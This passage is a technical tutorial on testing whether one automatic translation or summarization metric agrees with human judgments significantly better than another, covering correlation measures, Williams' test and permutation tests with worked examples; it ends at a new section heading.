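# Testing whether one automatic metric agrees with human judgments better than another

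## The scores, the correlations and the question being tested

An automatic metric is a program or model that scores the quality of text another system has written, most often a translation or a summary. BLEU, for example, counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. A large language model prompted to score translations from 0 to 100 is also a metric. Researchers use metrics because human scoring is slow and expensive, but a metric is useful only to the extent that it agrees with human judgments. To measure that agreement, they collect human scores for a batch of outputs, run every metric on the same outputs, and rank the metrics by how well their scores agree with the human scores. This is usually called meta-evaluation.

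The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has compared automatic metrics against human judgments every year since 2007. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 metrics, including twelve general-purpose language models used as judges. The latest round (WMT, 2026) covers 21 language pairs and again ranks score-predicting metrics by their correlation with human scores.

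When two metrics have similar correlations with human judgments, say 0.72 and 0.70, the gap may reflect a real difference between the metrics, or it may vanish with another hundred texts or another dozen systems. For a long time, most papers did not check. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, noted that machine translation researchers generally ran no significance test on such gains.

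### The score tables

There are N systems and M inputs (source texts, called segments in machine translation), and each system produces one output per input. Scoring every output with a metric gives a table with N rows and M columns. X is the table for the first metric, Y is the table for the second metric, and Z is the table of human scores, so x<sub>ij</sub> is the first metric's score for system i on input j. Here is an invented example with four systems and three inputs.

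| System | X, inputs 1–3 | X mean | Y, inputs 1–3 | Y mean | Z, inputs 1–3 | Z mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 8, 7 | 7 | 7, 6, 8 | 7 | 9, 7, 8 | 8 |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 5, 7, 6 | 6 | 6, 8, 7 | 7 |
| C | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 6, 2, 1 | 3 | 7, 4, 4 | 5 |
| D | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 2, 5, 5 | 4 |

There is more than one way to boil two tables down to one number. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, work with two. The system-level correlation averages each row first and then correlates the N pairs of averages:

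$$r_{\text{sys}}(X,Z)=\operatorname{Corr}\left\{\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}x_{ij},\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}z_{ij}\right)\right\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

The input-level correlation takes one column at a time, correlates the N scores in it with the N human scores, and averages the M results:

$$r_{\text{input}}(X,Z)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\operatorname{Corr}\left\{(x_{ij},\,z_{ij})\right\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

"Corr" stands for one of three coefficients, each running from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

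$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(z_i-\bar z)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2}}$$

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that the metric and humans put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, N(N−1)/2.

Pairwise accuracy, which WMT used as its system-level measure from 2021 to 2023, is just the share of pairs in the same order. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, spell out how close it is to tau. If there are no ties, every pair is either in the same order or in the opposite one. With a share PA in the same order, the remaining 1 − PA are reversed, and

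$$\tau = PA-(1-PA) = 2\,PA-1$$

The two measures therefore always rank metrics identically, and a gap of 0.05 in pairwise accuracy is a gap of 0.10 in tau. Exact ties almost never occur between system averages. They are common between single outputs, especially when a language model hands out whole-number scores, and there the identity no longer holds as it stands. (WMT has since moved to soft pairwise accuracy, which also takes account of how confidently metric and humans separate each pair.)

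On the invented tables the measures come out like this:

| Agreement measure | X with Z | Y with Z | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level Pearson | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| System-level Spearman | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| System-level Kendall | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| System-level pairwise accuracy | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Input-level Kendall | 0.56 | 1.00 | −0.44 |

Y's only mistake at the system level is ranking D above C. The human averages for those two systems are only a point apart, so the mistake lowers Y's Pearson correlation only slightly. Kendall's correlation counts every reversed pair equally, however close the two systems are. Neither treatment is obviously right. Lavie and colleagues point out that rank-based measures ignore the size of a difference, while Pearson's r uses the size but assumes a constant slope between the two sets of scores and can be distorted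 by a few outlying systems.

The last row reverses the earlier result and favors Y, because Y orders the four outputs correctly on every input. X gets two of the six pairs wrong on input 1 and two more on input 2, but averaging the rows cancels these errors.

### Which level for which use

System-level agreement matters to someone choosing between systems, such as which model to publish or which configuration to ship. Thompson and colleagues trace the adoption of pairwise accuracy to the argument that a metric's main purpose is to guide this choice. Input-level agreement matters to someone judging single outputs, such as deciding which of several summaries of one article is best.

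A metric can be good at one level and mediocre at the other. In the 2025 WMT results for the 14 language pairs with reference translations, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 shared first place at the system level and came 18th at the segment level. YiSi-1, an older metric that compares word representations in the translation and the reference, came first at the segment level and fourth at the system level. Wei (2019), in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation*, reports that BLEU has system-level correlations above 0.9 for translation into English but segment-level correlations below 0.5.

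The label "segment-level" is used for different groupings of the scores, though. Wei's figures come from correlating segment scores directly, without the per-input grouping in the formula above. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) list four groupings: the two above, flattening the whole table into a single list of N × M scores, and correlating along each system's row and then averaging over systems. They note that WMT reported three different groupings as segment-level in 2022 but only one in the years just before and after. On SummEval, a widely used summarization data set, no two of their twelve combinations of grouping and coefficient ranked the metrics in exactly the same order. A test result therefore applies to only one agreement measure, and the hypothesis is unclear unless the paper specifies the grouping.

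### The hypotheses

The observed difference r(X,Z) − r(Y,Z) comes from one particular sample. Behind it stands a true difference, the value it would settle at with unlimited data of the same kind. Writing ρ for true agreement (many papers use the same letter for Spearman's coefficient, which is a different thing), Deutsch and colleagues test

$$H_0:\ \rho(X,Z)-\rho(Y,Z)\le 0 \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \rho(X,Z)-\rho(Y,Z)>0$$

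H₀, the null hypothesis, holds that X is no better than Y. H₁, the alternative, holds that X is better.

To test the null hypothesis that the two metrics agree with the humans equally well, one calculates the differences that would occur if it were true, either from a formula or by repeatedly shuffling scores between the metrics. The p-value is the share of those differences at least as large as the observed one. For example, if the observed difference is 0.04 and 30 out of 1,000 shuffles give 0.04 or more, then p = 0.03. The p-value measures how unusual the data would be if the null hypothesis were true, not the probability that it is true.

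Researchers reject the null when p is at or below a threshold they fixed beforehand, which at WMT is 0.05. A false positive is a rejection when X is in fact no better, and a sound test at the 0.05 threshold produces one in at most 5% of such cases. A test can also miss a real advantage. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when X really is better. A test that never rejected the null would have no false positives but also no power, so neither number means much without the other. Power rises with the size of the true gap and the amount of data, so "no significant difference" on a small data set is weak evidence that two metrics are equally good.

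The hypotheses above are one-sided because only differences in favour of X count against the null. A two-sided test takes "the two agree equally well" as its null and counts large differences in either direction against it. Gao and colleagues run a two-sided test by comparing absolute values. If another 28 of the 1,000 shuffles in the example give −0.04 or less, the two-sided p-value is 58 in 1,000, or 0.058, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. A one-sided test suits a claim fixed in advance, such as "the new metric beats BLEU". Someone who first looks at which metric scored higher and then runs a one-sided test in that direction doubles the false positive rate from 5% to 10%.

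### Two questions that look the same

The p-value that standard statistics packages print next to a correlation is for the null hypothesis that the correlation is zero, not that two correlations are equal. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) gives the example of two metrics that correlate at 0.70 and 0.72 with 500 human judgments. Both correlations are clearly above zero, but that doesn't show whether the difference of 0.02 between them is more than chance.

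The mix-up can mislead when there are few systems. With 14 systems, two metrics with Pearson correlations of 0.55 and 0.51 get p-values of about 0.04 and 0.06 in the usual two-sided test against zero. The first metric can seem better because only its correlation is significant, but neither test checks whether the difference of 0.04 between the correlations is significant. Deutsch and colleagues found that some summarization papers, including the 2004 paper that introduced the standard metric ROUGE, reported only the test against zero.

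The other question easily confused with this one is whether one *system* beats another. Answering it takes only one table. One compares row A with row B, input by input, and tests whether the difference in their averages could be due to chance. The sample is the M inputs, and since M is often large, these tests can detect small differences. Comparing metrics takes all three tables and one agreement number per metric. The two tasks share vocabulary because researchers use permutation tests for both. Comparing two metrics by soft pairwise accuracy involves both kinds of test, since each metric's score is computed using p-values for "system i beats system j", and a researcher then runs a separate test on the resulting scores.

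### What the claim covers

"Unlimited data of the same kind" is ambiguous. We can use the same three tables to test three different claims, depending on what we imagine sampling again.

A company with a fixed set of translation systems may want to know which metric will track human opinion of those systems on next month's documents. In that case, only the inputs are new. Someone who maintains a benchmark with a frozen test set will instead be scoring new systems on the same inputs. Most people who read a metrics paper will run the metric on their own systems and their own texts, so both will be new. Deutsch and colleagues consider this last case the normal one in summarization.

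The invented tables show why the choice matters. At the system level, X leads Y by 0.33 in Kendall's tau. The lead disappears without system C, because both metrics order the remaining three systems correctly. It also disappears if all four systems are kept but input 3 is removed. The lead therefore depends on both the systems and the inputs, and a test that holds the systems fixed can detect only the dependence on the inputs.

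In real data the two sides are rarely the same size.

| Data set | Task | Systems (N) | Inputs (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC 2008 | summarization | 58 | 48 |
| SummEval | summarization | 16 | 100 |
| HANNA | story generation | 6 | 60 |
| WMT22 English–German | translation | 14 | 1,315 |
| WMT23 Japanese–English | translation | 17 | 1,120 |
| WMT24 Czech–Ukrainian | translation | 11 | 1,955 |

The translation figures come from *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* by Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), who chose those datasets partly for their many inputs. Except for TAC 2008, a summarization evaluation with an unusually large number of systems, the datasets have fewer systems than inputs. In translation, inputs often outnumber systems by a factor of fifty or more.

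The small number of systems seriously limits a system-level correlation. With 14 systems there are 14 points on the plot, whatever M is. Four times as many inputs would roughly halve the noise in each point's position without adding any points. Gao and colleagues blame the small number of systems for the weak and unstable metric rankings that the usual system-level measures produce. The input-level correlation has the same problem. It averages over a thousand columns, but every column holds the same 14 systems, so a different set of systems would shift all thousand correlations at once.

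Simulations on the summarization data support this. Deutsch and colleagues found that a metric's correlation varied more with the choice of systems than with the choice of inputs. A test that varies only the inputs therefore leaves out the larger source of uncertainty. That is fine for the company with the fixed line-up, but it understates the uncertainty when a paper recommends its metric for systems nobody has built yet.

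Inputs may not stay plentiful either. WMT has moved to long, multi-sentence segments, and Lavie and colleagues note that each language pair therefore had fewer segments in 2025 than in earlier years, with around 20 systems to score.

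## Why correlations with the same human scores need their own test, and how Williams' test works

With only a dozen or so systems, a metric's correlation with human scores depends heavily on which systems happened to take part, but much of this luck affects every metric at once. If the sample includes one terrible system, any reasonable metric will give it a low score, and every metric's correlation goes up. If the annotators were oddly generous to one system, the correlation goes down for every metric that scored it sensibly. Comparing two metrics means subtracting one correlation from the other, which cancels the luck they share.

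### The variance of a difference

Write r<sub>XZ</sub> and r<sub>YZ</sub> for the two metrics' correlations with the human scores, and r<sub>XY</sub> for the metrics' correlation with each other. The variance of a correlation is a measure of how much it would change from one sample of systems to the next. For the difference between two of them,

$$\operatorname{Var}(r_{XZ}-r_{YZ})=\operatorname{Var}(r_{XZ})+\operatorname{Var}(r_{YZ})-2\operatorname{Cov}(r_{XZ},r_{YZ})$$

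The covariance is positive when the two correlations rise and fall together. If both have variance s², and c is the correlation between them over repeated samples, the right-hand side is 2s²(1 − c). The standard error of the difference is 1.41s at c = 0 but only 0.51s at c = 0.87, so in the second case a difference a little over a third as large is the same number of standard errors from zero.

The value of c depends mostly on how alike the two metrics are. The statisticians Olive Dunn and Virginia Clark worked out a large-sample formula for it in 1969, which Diedenhofen (2022), in *Comparing Correlations*, the manual of a free software package for such tests, gives as

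$$c=\frac{r_{XY}(1-r_{XZ}^2-r_{YZ}^2)-\tfrac12 r_{XZ}r_{YZ}(1-r_{XZ}^2-r_{YZ}^2-r_{XY}^2)}{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}$$

(Strictly, this is the correlation between the two values after a transformation described below.) For two metrics that correlate with human scores at 0.90 and 0.80, c is 0.39 if the metrics correlate with each other at 0.75, and c is 0.87 if they correlate at 0.95.

Correlations like 0.95 are common between translation metrics. Graham and Baldwin correlated every pair of metrics from the 2012 WMT evaluation of Spanish–English translation, and a large share of the pairs had correlations above 0.9. Some of this is mathematically necessary, since two metrics that both correlate strongly with the human scores can't be very different from each other. If their correlations with the human scores are 0.90 and 0.80, their correlation with each other, r<sub>XY</sub>, must lie between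 0.46 and 0.98.

Two metrics that both correlate positively with human scores don't have to correlate positively with each other, although Graham and Baldwin claim they must. The inequality in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* (García-Pérez, 2024) shows that two metrics that each correlate at 0.50 with humans can correlate with each other anywhere from −0.50 to 1. A positive correlation between the metrics is guaranteed only when the squares of their correlations with humans add up to more than 1, which is usual for system averages and rare for single outputs.

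### Two common errors

The first error is to treat the two correlations as independent. The standard test for independent correlations starts with Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1 so that sampling error is roughly normal and has the same size everywhere:

$$f(r)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

With n systems in each sample, the test statistic is

$$z=\frac{f(r_{XZ})-f(r_{YZ})}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-3}+\frac{1}{n-3}}}$$

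For 14 systems and correlations of 0.90 and 0.80, the transformed values are 1.472 and 1.099. Their difference is 0.374, the standard error is √(2/11) = 0.426, and z is 0.88, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.19. This p-value would be right if one research group had tested metric X on 14 systems and another had tested metric Y on 14 different systems with different annotators. When both metrics score the same 14 systems, the formula leaves out the covariance between the two correlations, so the test usually overstates the uncertainty and misses real differences.

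The second error is to put a confidence interval around each correlation and conclude from overlapping intervals that the metrics don't differ. With 14 systems, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.71 to 0.97, and the interval for 0.80 runs from 0.47 to 0.93, so the two overlap between 0.71 and 0.93. They would stop overlapping only if the lower correlation fell to about 0.28.

Overlap is a bad criterion even for independent correlations. Two intervals separate only when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, but the uncertainty of the difference depends on the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller. For intervals of equal width, the overlap rule therefore requires a gap 1.41 times as large as necessary. Dependence makes the problem worse because the individual intervals contain no information about r<sub>XY</sub>, so the same two intervals are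 compatible with either a clear difference between the metrics or no detectable difference. Graham and Baldwin reject single-metric intervals for this comparison, and *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE* (Graham, 2015) makes the same objection to their use in summarization.

### The formula

Williams' test, which the statistician Evan Williams published in 1959, takes all three correlations into account:

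$$t=(r_{XZ}-r_{YZ})\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{XY})}{2K\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\bar r^{\,2}(1-r_{XY})^3}}$$

where

$$K=1-r_{XY}^2-r_{XZ}^2-r_{YZ}^2+2\,r_{XY}r_{XZ}r_{YZ},\qquad \bar r=\frac{r_{XZ}+r_{YZ}}{2}$$

- n is the number of points in each correlation, so for system-level correlations it is the number of systems N.
- r<sub>XZ</sub> − r<sub>YZ</sub> is the observed difference.
- K is the determinant of the table of the three correlations. It equals 1 when all three are zero and falls to 0 when any one of the three sets of scores is an exact weighted sum of the other two.
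- r̄ is the average of the two correlations with humans.

If the two true correlations are equal and the scores follow a normal distribution, t approximately follows Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. With 14 systems, this gives 11 degrees of freedom, and t must exceed 1.80 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The second term in the denominator corrects a flaw in an older test, though the correction is minor for similar metrics. Without that term, the formula reduces to one Harold Hotelling published in 1940, which remained the standard in psychology for decades. Meng, Rosenthal and Rubin (1992), in *Comparing Correlated Correlation Coefficients*, give an extreme case in which Hotelling's test fails. Let X and Y be independent, and let Z be their sum, rescaled. The true correlations r<sub>XZ</sub> and r<sub>YZ</sub> are both 0.71, yet the test essentially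 always rejects equality. Because X and Y determine Z exactly, K is zero, and the formula divides any chance difference between the sample correlations by zero. Williams' extra term keeps the denominator above zero. Meng and colleagues explain that Hotelling's test treats the values of X and Y in the sample as fixed, and so tests a different hypothesis that is almost never of interest.

Taking the formula from a checked program is safer than taking it from an article. Diedenhofen lists several published versions with misprints, including one that omits the cube on the factor (1 − r<sub>XY</sub>). In the example below, that error would lower t from 2.63 to 1.87.

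### A worked example

Take the same 14 systems, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.80, and suppose the metrics correlate with each other at 0.75. Then

$$K=1-0.5625-0.81-0.64+2(0.75)(0.90)(0.80)=0.0675$$

The top of the fraction is 13 × 1.75 = 22.75. The bottom is 2 × 0.0675 × 13/11 + 0.7225 × 0.25³ = 0.1595 + 0.0113 = 0.1708. So

$$t=0.10\times\sqrt{22.75/0.1708}=1.15$$

with a one-sided p-value of 0.14. That is only slightly better than the 0.19 from the independent test.

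If the metrics correlate at 0.95 instead and nothing else changes, K falls to 0.0155, the numerator becomes 25.35, the denominator becomes 0.0367, and t is 2.63. The p-value is 0.012, so the same gap on the same number of systems is now significant.

| r<sub>XY</sub> | K | t | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.0540 | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.0675 | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| 0.85 | 0.0515 | 1.39 | 0.10 |
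| 0.90 | 0.0360 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.0155 | 2.63 | 0.01 |

Nearly all the gain comes at the top of the range. Between 0.60 and 0.75, the similarity of the metrics hardly affects t, and t rises slightly as their similarity falls below 0.60. The usual rule that more similar metrics give a more powerful test doesn't always hold, but it is sound for the pairs people mostly compare, such as two versions of the same metric.

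With the same formula, we can find the smallest difference between correlations that would be significant with 14 systems when the better metric correlates at 0.90. We can also find how many systems are needed for the difference between 0.90 and 0.80 to be significant.

| Test (one-sided, 5% level) | Smallest significant gap, 14 systems | Systems needed for 0.90 against 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent correlations | about 0.25 | 42 |
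| Williams, r<sub>XY</sub> = 0.75 | about 0.17 | 28 |
| Williams, r<sub>XY</sub> = 0.95 | about 0.07 | 10 |

These thresholds apply to the sample values. To have a good chance of passing them, a study needs a larger true gap or more systems.

Some metrics count errors, so a lower score is better and the correlation with human scores is negative. Graham and Baldwin handle this by taking absolute values of the correlations, and the Python library nlpstats does the same with all three. This is harmless for error metrics, but if a metric meant to rise with quality ranks systems backwards, the absolute value hides the failure by turning a correlation of −0.5 into 0.5. Reversing the sign of an error metric's scores before computing anything avoids the problem. García-Pérez gives an example of how much the choice of sign can matter. With 100 observations, correlations of −0.22 and 0.17, and −0.35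 between the two predictors, the test of equal correlations gives a two-sided p of 0.018. Reversing one predictor's sign gives a p of 0.66, which is also correct but answers a different question.

### What happened to the published rankings

Graham and Baldwin brought Williams' test into machine translation and reran the 2012 WMT comparison for seven language pairs, with one-sided tests at the 5% level.

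For Spanish–English, about 60% of the metric pairs differed significantly, but TerrorCat, the metric with the highest correlation, did not significantly beat any of the next four. For the other language pairs, the share of significant differences ranged from 3% for Czech–English to 82% for English–French, and no language pair had an outright winner. Only 34% of metrics significantly outperformed BLEU for a given language pair, and none did so for every language pair. Much of the claimed progress over BLEU therefore lacked statistical support, although with so few systems, BLEU may still have been worse than its rivals.

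Graham applied the test to summarization with data from DUC-2004, a US government evaluation of summarizers. The standard metric there was ROUGE, which counts overlapping words and phrases much as BLEU does. Graham compared BLEU and 192 variants of ROUGE, which differed in settings such as how long the phrases are and whether to strip word endings or drop common words. For the human score, Graham averaged the annotators' ratings of content and linguistic quality.

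BLEU had the highest correlation, 0.797, surprisingly for a translation metric. The best ROUGE variant reached 0.786, which was not significantly lower, and the worst reached 0.293. The ROUGE variants that earlier work had recommended did significantly worse than several others. This affected conclusions about the summarizers. When Graham rescored a published comparison of twelve summarizers with the best variant, the system that had been fourth came first.

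The results also show how similarity between metrics affects the test. BLEU's correlation with human scores was 0.141 higher than one ROUGE variant's, but the difference was not significant. Its lead of only 0.067 over another variant was significant, because that variant's scores correlated much more strongly with BLEU's. Of the 192 variants, 80 were not significantly worse than any other metric. One of these 80 had a correlation of 0.656, while a variant at 0.730 was not among them.

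So a metric can stay among the apparent winners just because its scores have little in common with other metrics' scores. Every comparison with it has low power, so no other metric significantly beats it. Ranking metrics by how many others they significantly beat has the opposite effect, favoring a metric that resembles many competitors because its tests have more power and so produce more wins. Graham and Baldwin warn against that kind of ranking and recommend reading each pairwise test on its own.

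WMT adopted the test for its metrics evaluation. Under the rule in force in 2017, as Wei describes it, every metric that no other metric significantly outperformed was a winner, which produced nine joint winners for Chinese–English. Wei also lists three reasons why WMT preferred Pearson's r to rank correlations, one of which is that a significance test existed for Pearson's r.

### The alternatives from statistics

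Williams' test is one of at least ten for this problem. Most of the serious competitors work on Fisher's transformed scale and put the dependence back into the formula. Dunn and Clark's version is

$$z=\frac{\bigl(f(r_{XZ})-f(r_{YZ})\bigr)\sqrt{n-3}}{\sqrt{2-2c}}$$

with c as above. If c is zero, this is exactly the test for independent correlations. James Steiger proposed a variant in 1980 that replaces both human correlations in c with their average, since the null hypothesis holds that they are equal. Meng and colleagues simplified the formula so that one could do it on a pocket calculator, and extended it to more than two correlations.

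| Test | r<sub>XY</sub> = 0.75 | r<sub>XY</sub> = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | t = 1.15, p = 0.14 | t = 2.63, p = 0.012 |
| Dunn and Clark | z = 1.13, p = 0.13 | z = 2.42, p = 0.008 |
| Steiger | z = 1.12, p = 0.13 | z = 2.13, p = 0.016 |
| Meng and colleagues | z = 1.12, p = 0.13 | z = 2.13, p = 0.017 |

The tests agree closely in the first column and less closely in the second. Meng and colleagues anticipated this and advise using the exact variance instead of their shortcut when correlations reach about 0.8. They call such correlations "quite rare in psychological research", but they are routine in system-level translation evaluation, so the shortcut is a poor choice there.

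*Toward using confidence intervals to compare correlations* (Zou, 2007) constructs a confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations. The method starts from the separate interval for each correlation, preserves their asymmetry, and corrects for the dependence between the correlations. An interval is more informative than a p-value because it also gives the range of plausible differences. Resampling the data can also produce an interval, and it does not require normal scores. For the example with r<sub>XY</sub> = 0.95, Zou's 95% interval runs from −0.001 to 0.37, which just includes zero, although Williams' test gives a two-sided p of 0.024.

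Statisticians have compared these tests by generating artificial data with known correlations and counting how often each test rejects the null hypothesis. Hittner, May and Silver (2003), in *A Monte Carlo evaluation of tests for comparing dependent correlations*, ran eight tests on samples of 20 to 300 and found that Dunn and Clark's z and Williams' t performed best overall. But the predictors in their data never correlated above 0.6 with each other, so the study didn't cover the range where most metric pairs lie.

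García-Pérez covered that range, with predictor correlations from −0.9 to 0.9, sample sizes from 20 to 200, and 500,000 simulated samples for each combination in the error-rate study. With normal data, five of the ten tests had false positive rates close to 5% and practically identical power. In order of preference, they were Williams, Dunn and Clark, Steiger, Meng and colleagues, and Zou. Zou's interval was the least accurate of the five for small samples with very similar predictors, as in the example above. This later and much larger simulation slightly favors Williams' test over the tests on Fisher's scale that Meng and colleagues recommended in 1992.

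The other five tests, including Hotelling's, had clearly inaccurate false positive rates for at least some combinations of correlations. Researchers still use them. García-Pérez found 27 psychology papers from 2023 that compared dependent correlations with the package Diedenhofen maintains, which prints the results of all ten tests by default. Seven of the papers relied on one of the defective tests, and ten did not identify the test used.

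The choice of test matters less with plenty of data. In an example from *cocor* (Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) with 291 people and correlations of 0.10 and 0.32, all nine tests that yield a p-value give one between 0.005 and 0.007.

### Where the test stops being reliable

All these tests assume that the three sets of scores jointly follow a normal distribution. García-Pérez tried several departures from this. Some, such as uniform or mildly skewed scores, were nearly harmless, but others pushed the false positive rate of Williams' test far above 5%. Strongly skewed data raised it the most. Mixtures in which 10% of the points came from a wider normal distribution also raised it, and the wider that distribution was, the more they did so. Larger samples made the problem worse, and it affected all five good tests.

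The mixtures reasonably resemble an evaluation in which most systems are close in quality and one or two are far off. In the 2012 Spanish–English data, the metrics AMBER and TerrorCat ordered the systems equally well, each with a Spearman correlation of 0.965, but their Pearson correlations were 0.881 and 0.971. Graham and Baldwin trace most of this gap to the system with the lowest human score. Checking for normality first doesn't help much, since a small sample will often pass a normality test even if it comes from such a mixture.

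Strictly speaking, the formula also applies only to Pearson's r. Software will accept Spearman's or Kendall's coefficients instead, and nlpstats offers all three, but the derivation does not guarantee that the result follows a t distribution with them. The test has no version for pairwise accuracy.

The small number of systems is another problem. The simulations by Hittner and colleagues and by García-Pérez start at samples of 20, and most of the data sets described earlier have fewer systems than that. Any claim about how well the test keeps its 5% error rate with 6 or 14 systems is therefore partly an extrapolation, even for normal data. The test also has less power with fewer systems. With six systems, the example that gave p = 0.012 would give p = 0.13. Deutsch and colleagues also measured low power for the test on summarization data.

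Input-level correlations raise a different problem. Williams' formula needs a sample size n, and an average of 1,315 correlations, each computed over 14 systems, doesn't have one. The nlpstats code assumes that n is the number of systems. A hypothetical example with the dimensions of the WMT22 English–German data shows how much this assumption matters. In it, two metrics have input-level correlations of 0.45 and 0.42 with humans and 0.75 with each other.

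| Value used for n | t | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (systems) | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 1,315 (inputs) | 1.73 | 0.04 |
| 18,410 (outputs) | 6.50 | below 0.000000001 |

None of these p-values is right. The first loses everything gained by averaging over inputs, and the other two are calculated as if each input had 14 new systems.

Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015), in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, did not use the average. They collected at least 15 human ratings for each of 840 Spanish–English translations and computed a single Pearson correlation over the whole pool, which gives the formula a definite n. Three metrics, with correlations of 0.484, 0.483 and 0.465, were joint best. Pooling changes the question, because a metric now has to score translations of different source sentences on a common scale. It also requires the translations to be roughly independent.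 Independence is a reasonable approximation for a few hundred translations sampled at random from a large evaluation, but not for a complete table with every system on every input.

Finally, the system-level test does not use the number of inputs. If two evaluations of 14 systems give the same three correlations, Williams' test gives the same p-value whether the averages come from 50 inputs or 5,000. The formula treats the systems as a random sample and the test set as fixed, so of the three claims in the previous section, it fits the one about new systems on the same inputs. The test cannot detect whether X leads only because a few texts happen to suit it.

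## How to run the permutation test: swapping scores by input, by system or by output

Williams' test reduces the score tables to three correlations and compares the result with a theoretical distribution, which is accurate only for roughly normal scores. A permutation test instead compares the observed gap in agreement with the gaps that appear when some scores are randomly swapped between the two metrics. If the metrics agree equally well with humans, it should make no difference which of them produced which scores, so random swaps should often produce a gap as large as the observed one. If they almost never do, chance is a poor explanation of the gap. The test doesn't require normally distributed scores and works with any agreement measure, including pairwise accuracy. It does assume that swapping scores leaves the distribution of the gap unchanged when the null hypothesis is true, which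 the next section examines.

### The steps

Deutsch and colleagues give the procedure as pseudocode for the three tables X, Y and Z:

1. Standardize X and Y, so that both metrics are on the same scale.
2. Compute the observed difference, δ = r(X,Z) − r(Y,Z).
3. Flip coins to decide which scores trade places, and build two new tables, X<sub>s</sub> and Y<sub>s</sub>. The human table Z stays as it is.
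4. Compute the shuffled difference, δ<sub>s</sub> = r(X<sub>s</sub>,Z) − r(Y<sub>s</sub>,Z).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a total of k times, with new coin flips each time.
6. Divide the number of shuffled differences that beat δ by k. The result is the p-value.

The invented tables from the first section are small enough that we can try every combination of swaps. X had a system-level Kendall correlation of 1.00 with the human scores and Y had 0.67, so the observed difference is 0.33. Suppose we flip a coin for each input to decide whether to swap all of X's scores on it with Y's. With three inputs, there are eight possible outcomes.

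| Inputs swapped | Kendall, X<sub>s</sub> | Kendall, Y<sub>s</sub> | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| all | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 |

Four of the eight differences are at least 0.33, so p is 0.50 and there is no evidence that X is better. Swapping inputs 2 and 3 produces the same two tables as swapping input 1, but with the names exchanged, so the difference has the same size but the opposite sign. Every outcome has a counterpart like this, so the shuffled differences are always symmetric around zero. When δ is positive, a two-sided p-value is therefore exactly twice the one-sided one, apart from sampling error.

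A test that goes through every outcome is an exact test. With 1,315 inputs there are 2<sup>1315</sup> outcomes, so in practice a program draws a random sample of them. Statisticians also call the sampled version an approximate randomization test.

### Which scores move together

Deutsch and colleagues describe three ways to choose which scores to swap between the two metrics. PERM-INPUTS flips one coin per input and, on heads, swaps that input's whole column of scores. PERM-SYSTEMS flips one coin per system and swaps whole rows. PERM-BOTH flips one coin per output and swaps individual scores. The pseudocode is for PERM-BOTH, and the other two methods differ only in step 3.

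| Variant | Scores that move together | Outcomes, 4 systems and 3 inputs | Coins, WMT22 English–German | Scope according to Deutsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERM-INPUTS | all systems on one input | 8 | 1,315 | new inputs, same systems |
| PERM-SYSTEMS | all inputs for one system | 16 | 14 | new systems, same inputs |
| PERM-BOTH | one output | 4,096 | 18,410 | new systems and new inputs |

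The last column matches the three claims in the first section. The company with a fixed set of translation systems would use PERM-INPUTS, the maintainer of a frozen test set would use PERM-SYSTEMS, and anyone recommending a metric for general use in a paper would use PERM-BOTH.

In Deutsch and colleagues' pseudocode, PERM-BOTH flips a separate coin for every output, though they also say that one can view it as swapping systems and then swapping inputs. That second procedure is different because it flips one coin per system and one per input, and an output ends up swapped when exactly one of its two coins comes up heads. With four systems and three inputs, it can produce only 64 of the 4,096 patterns that the pseudocode can. Flipping a coin for every output treats all twelve outputs as separate units, even when they come from the same system or the same source text. This matters for whether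 PERM-BOTH justifies the broad scope in the table.

Swapping by input or by output also requires a score for every output. Standard BLEU gives only one score per system, because it pools word counts over the whole test set. Thompson and colleagues instead average sentence-level BLEU scores, and they do the same for chrF, a similar metric based on characters. They believe recent WMT evaluations also did this. The averaged version of BLEU differs slightly from the one people report.

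### Putting both metrics on the same scale

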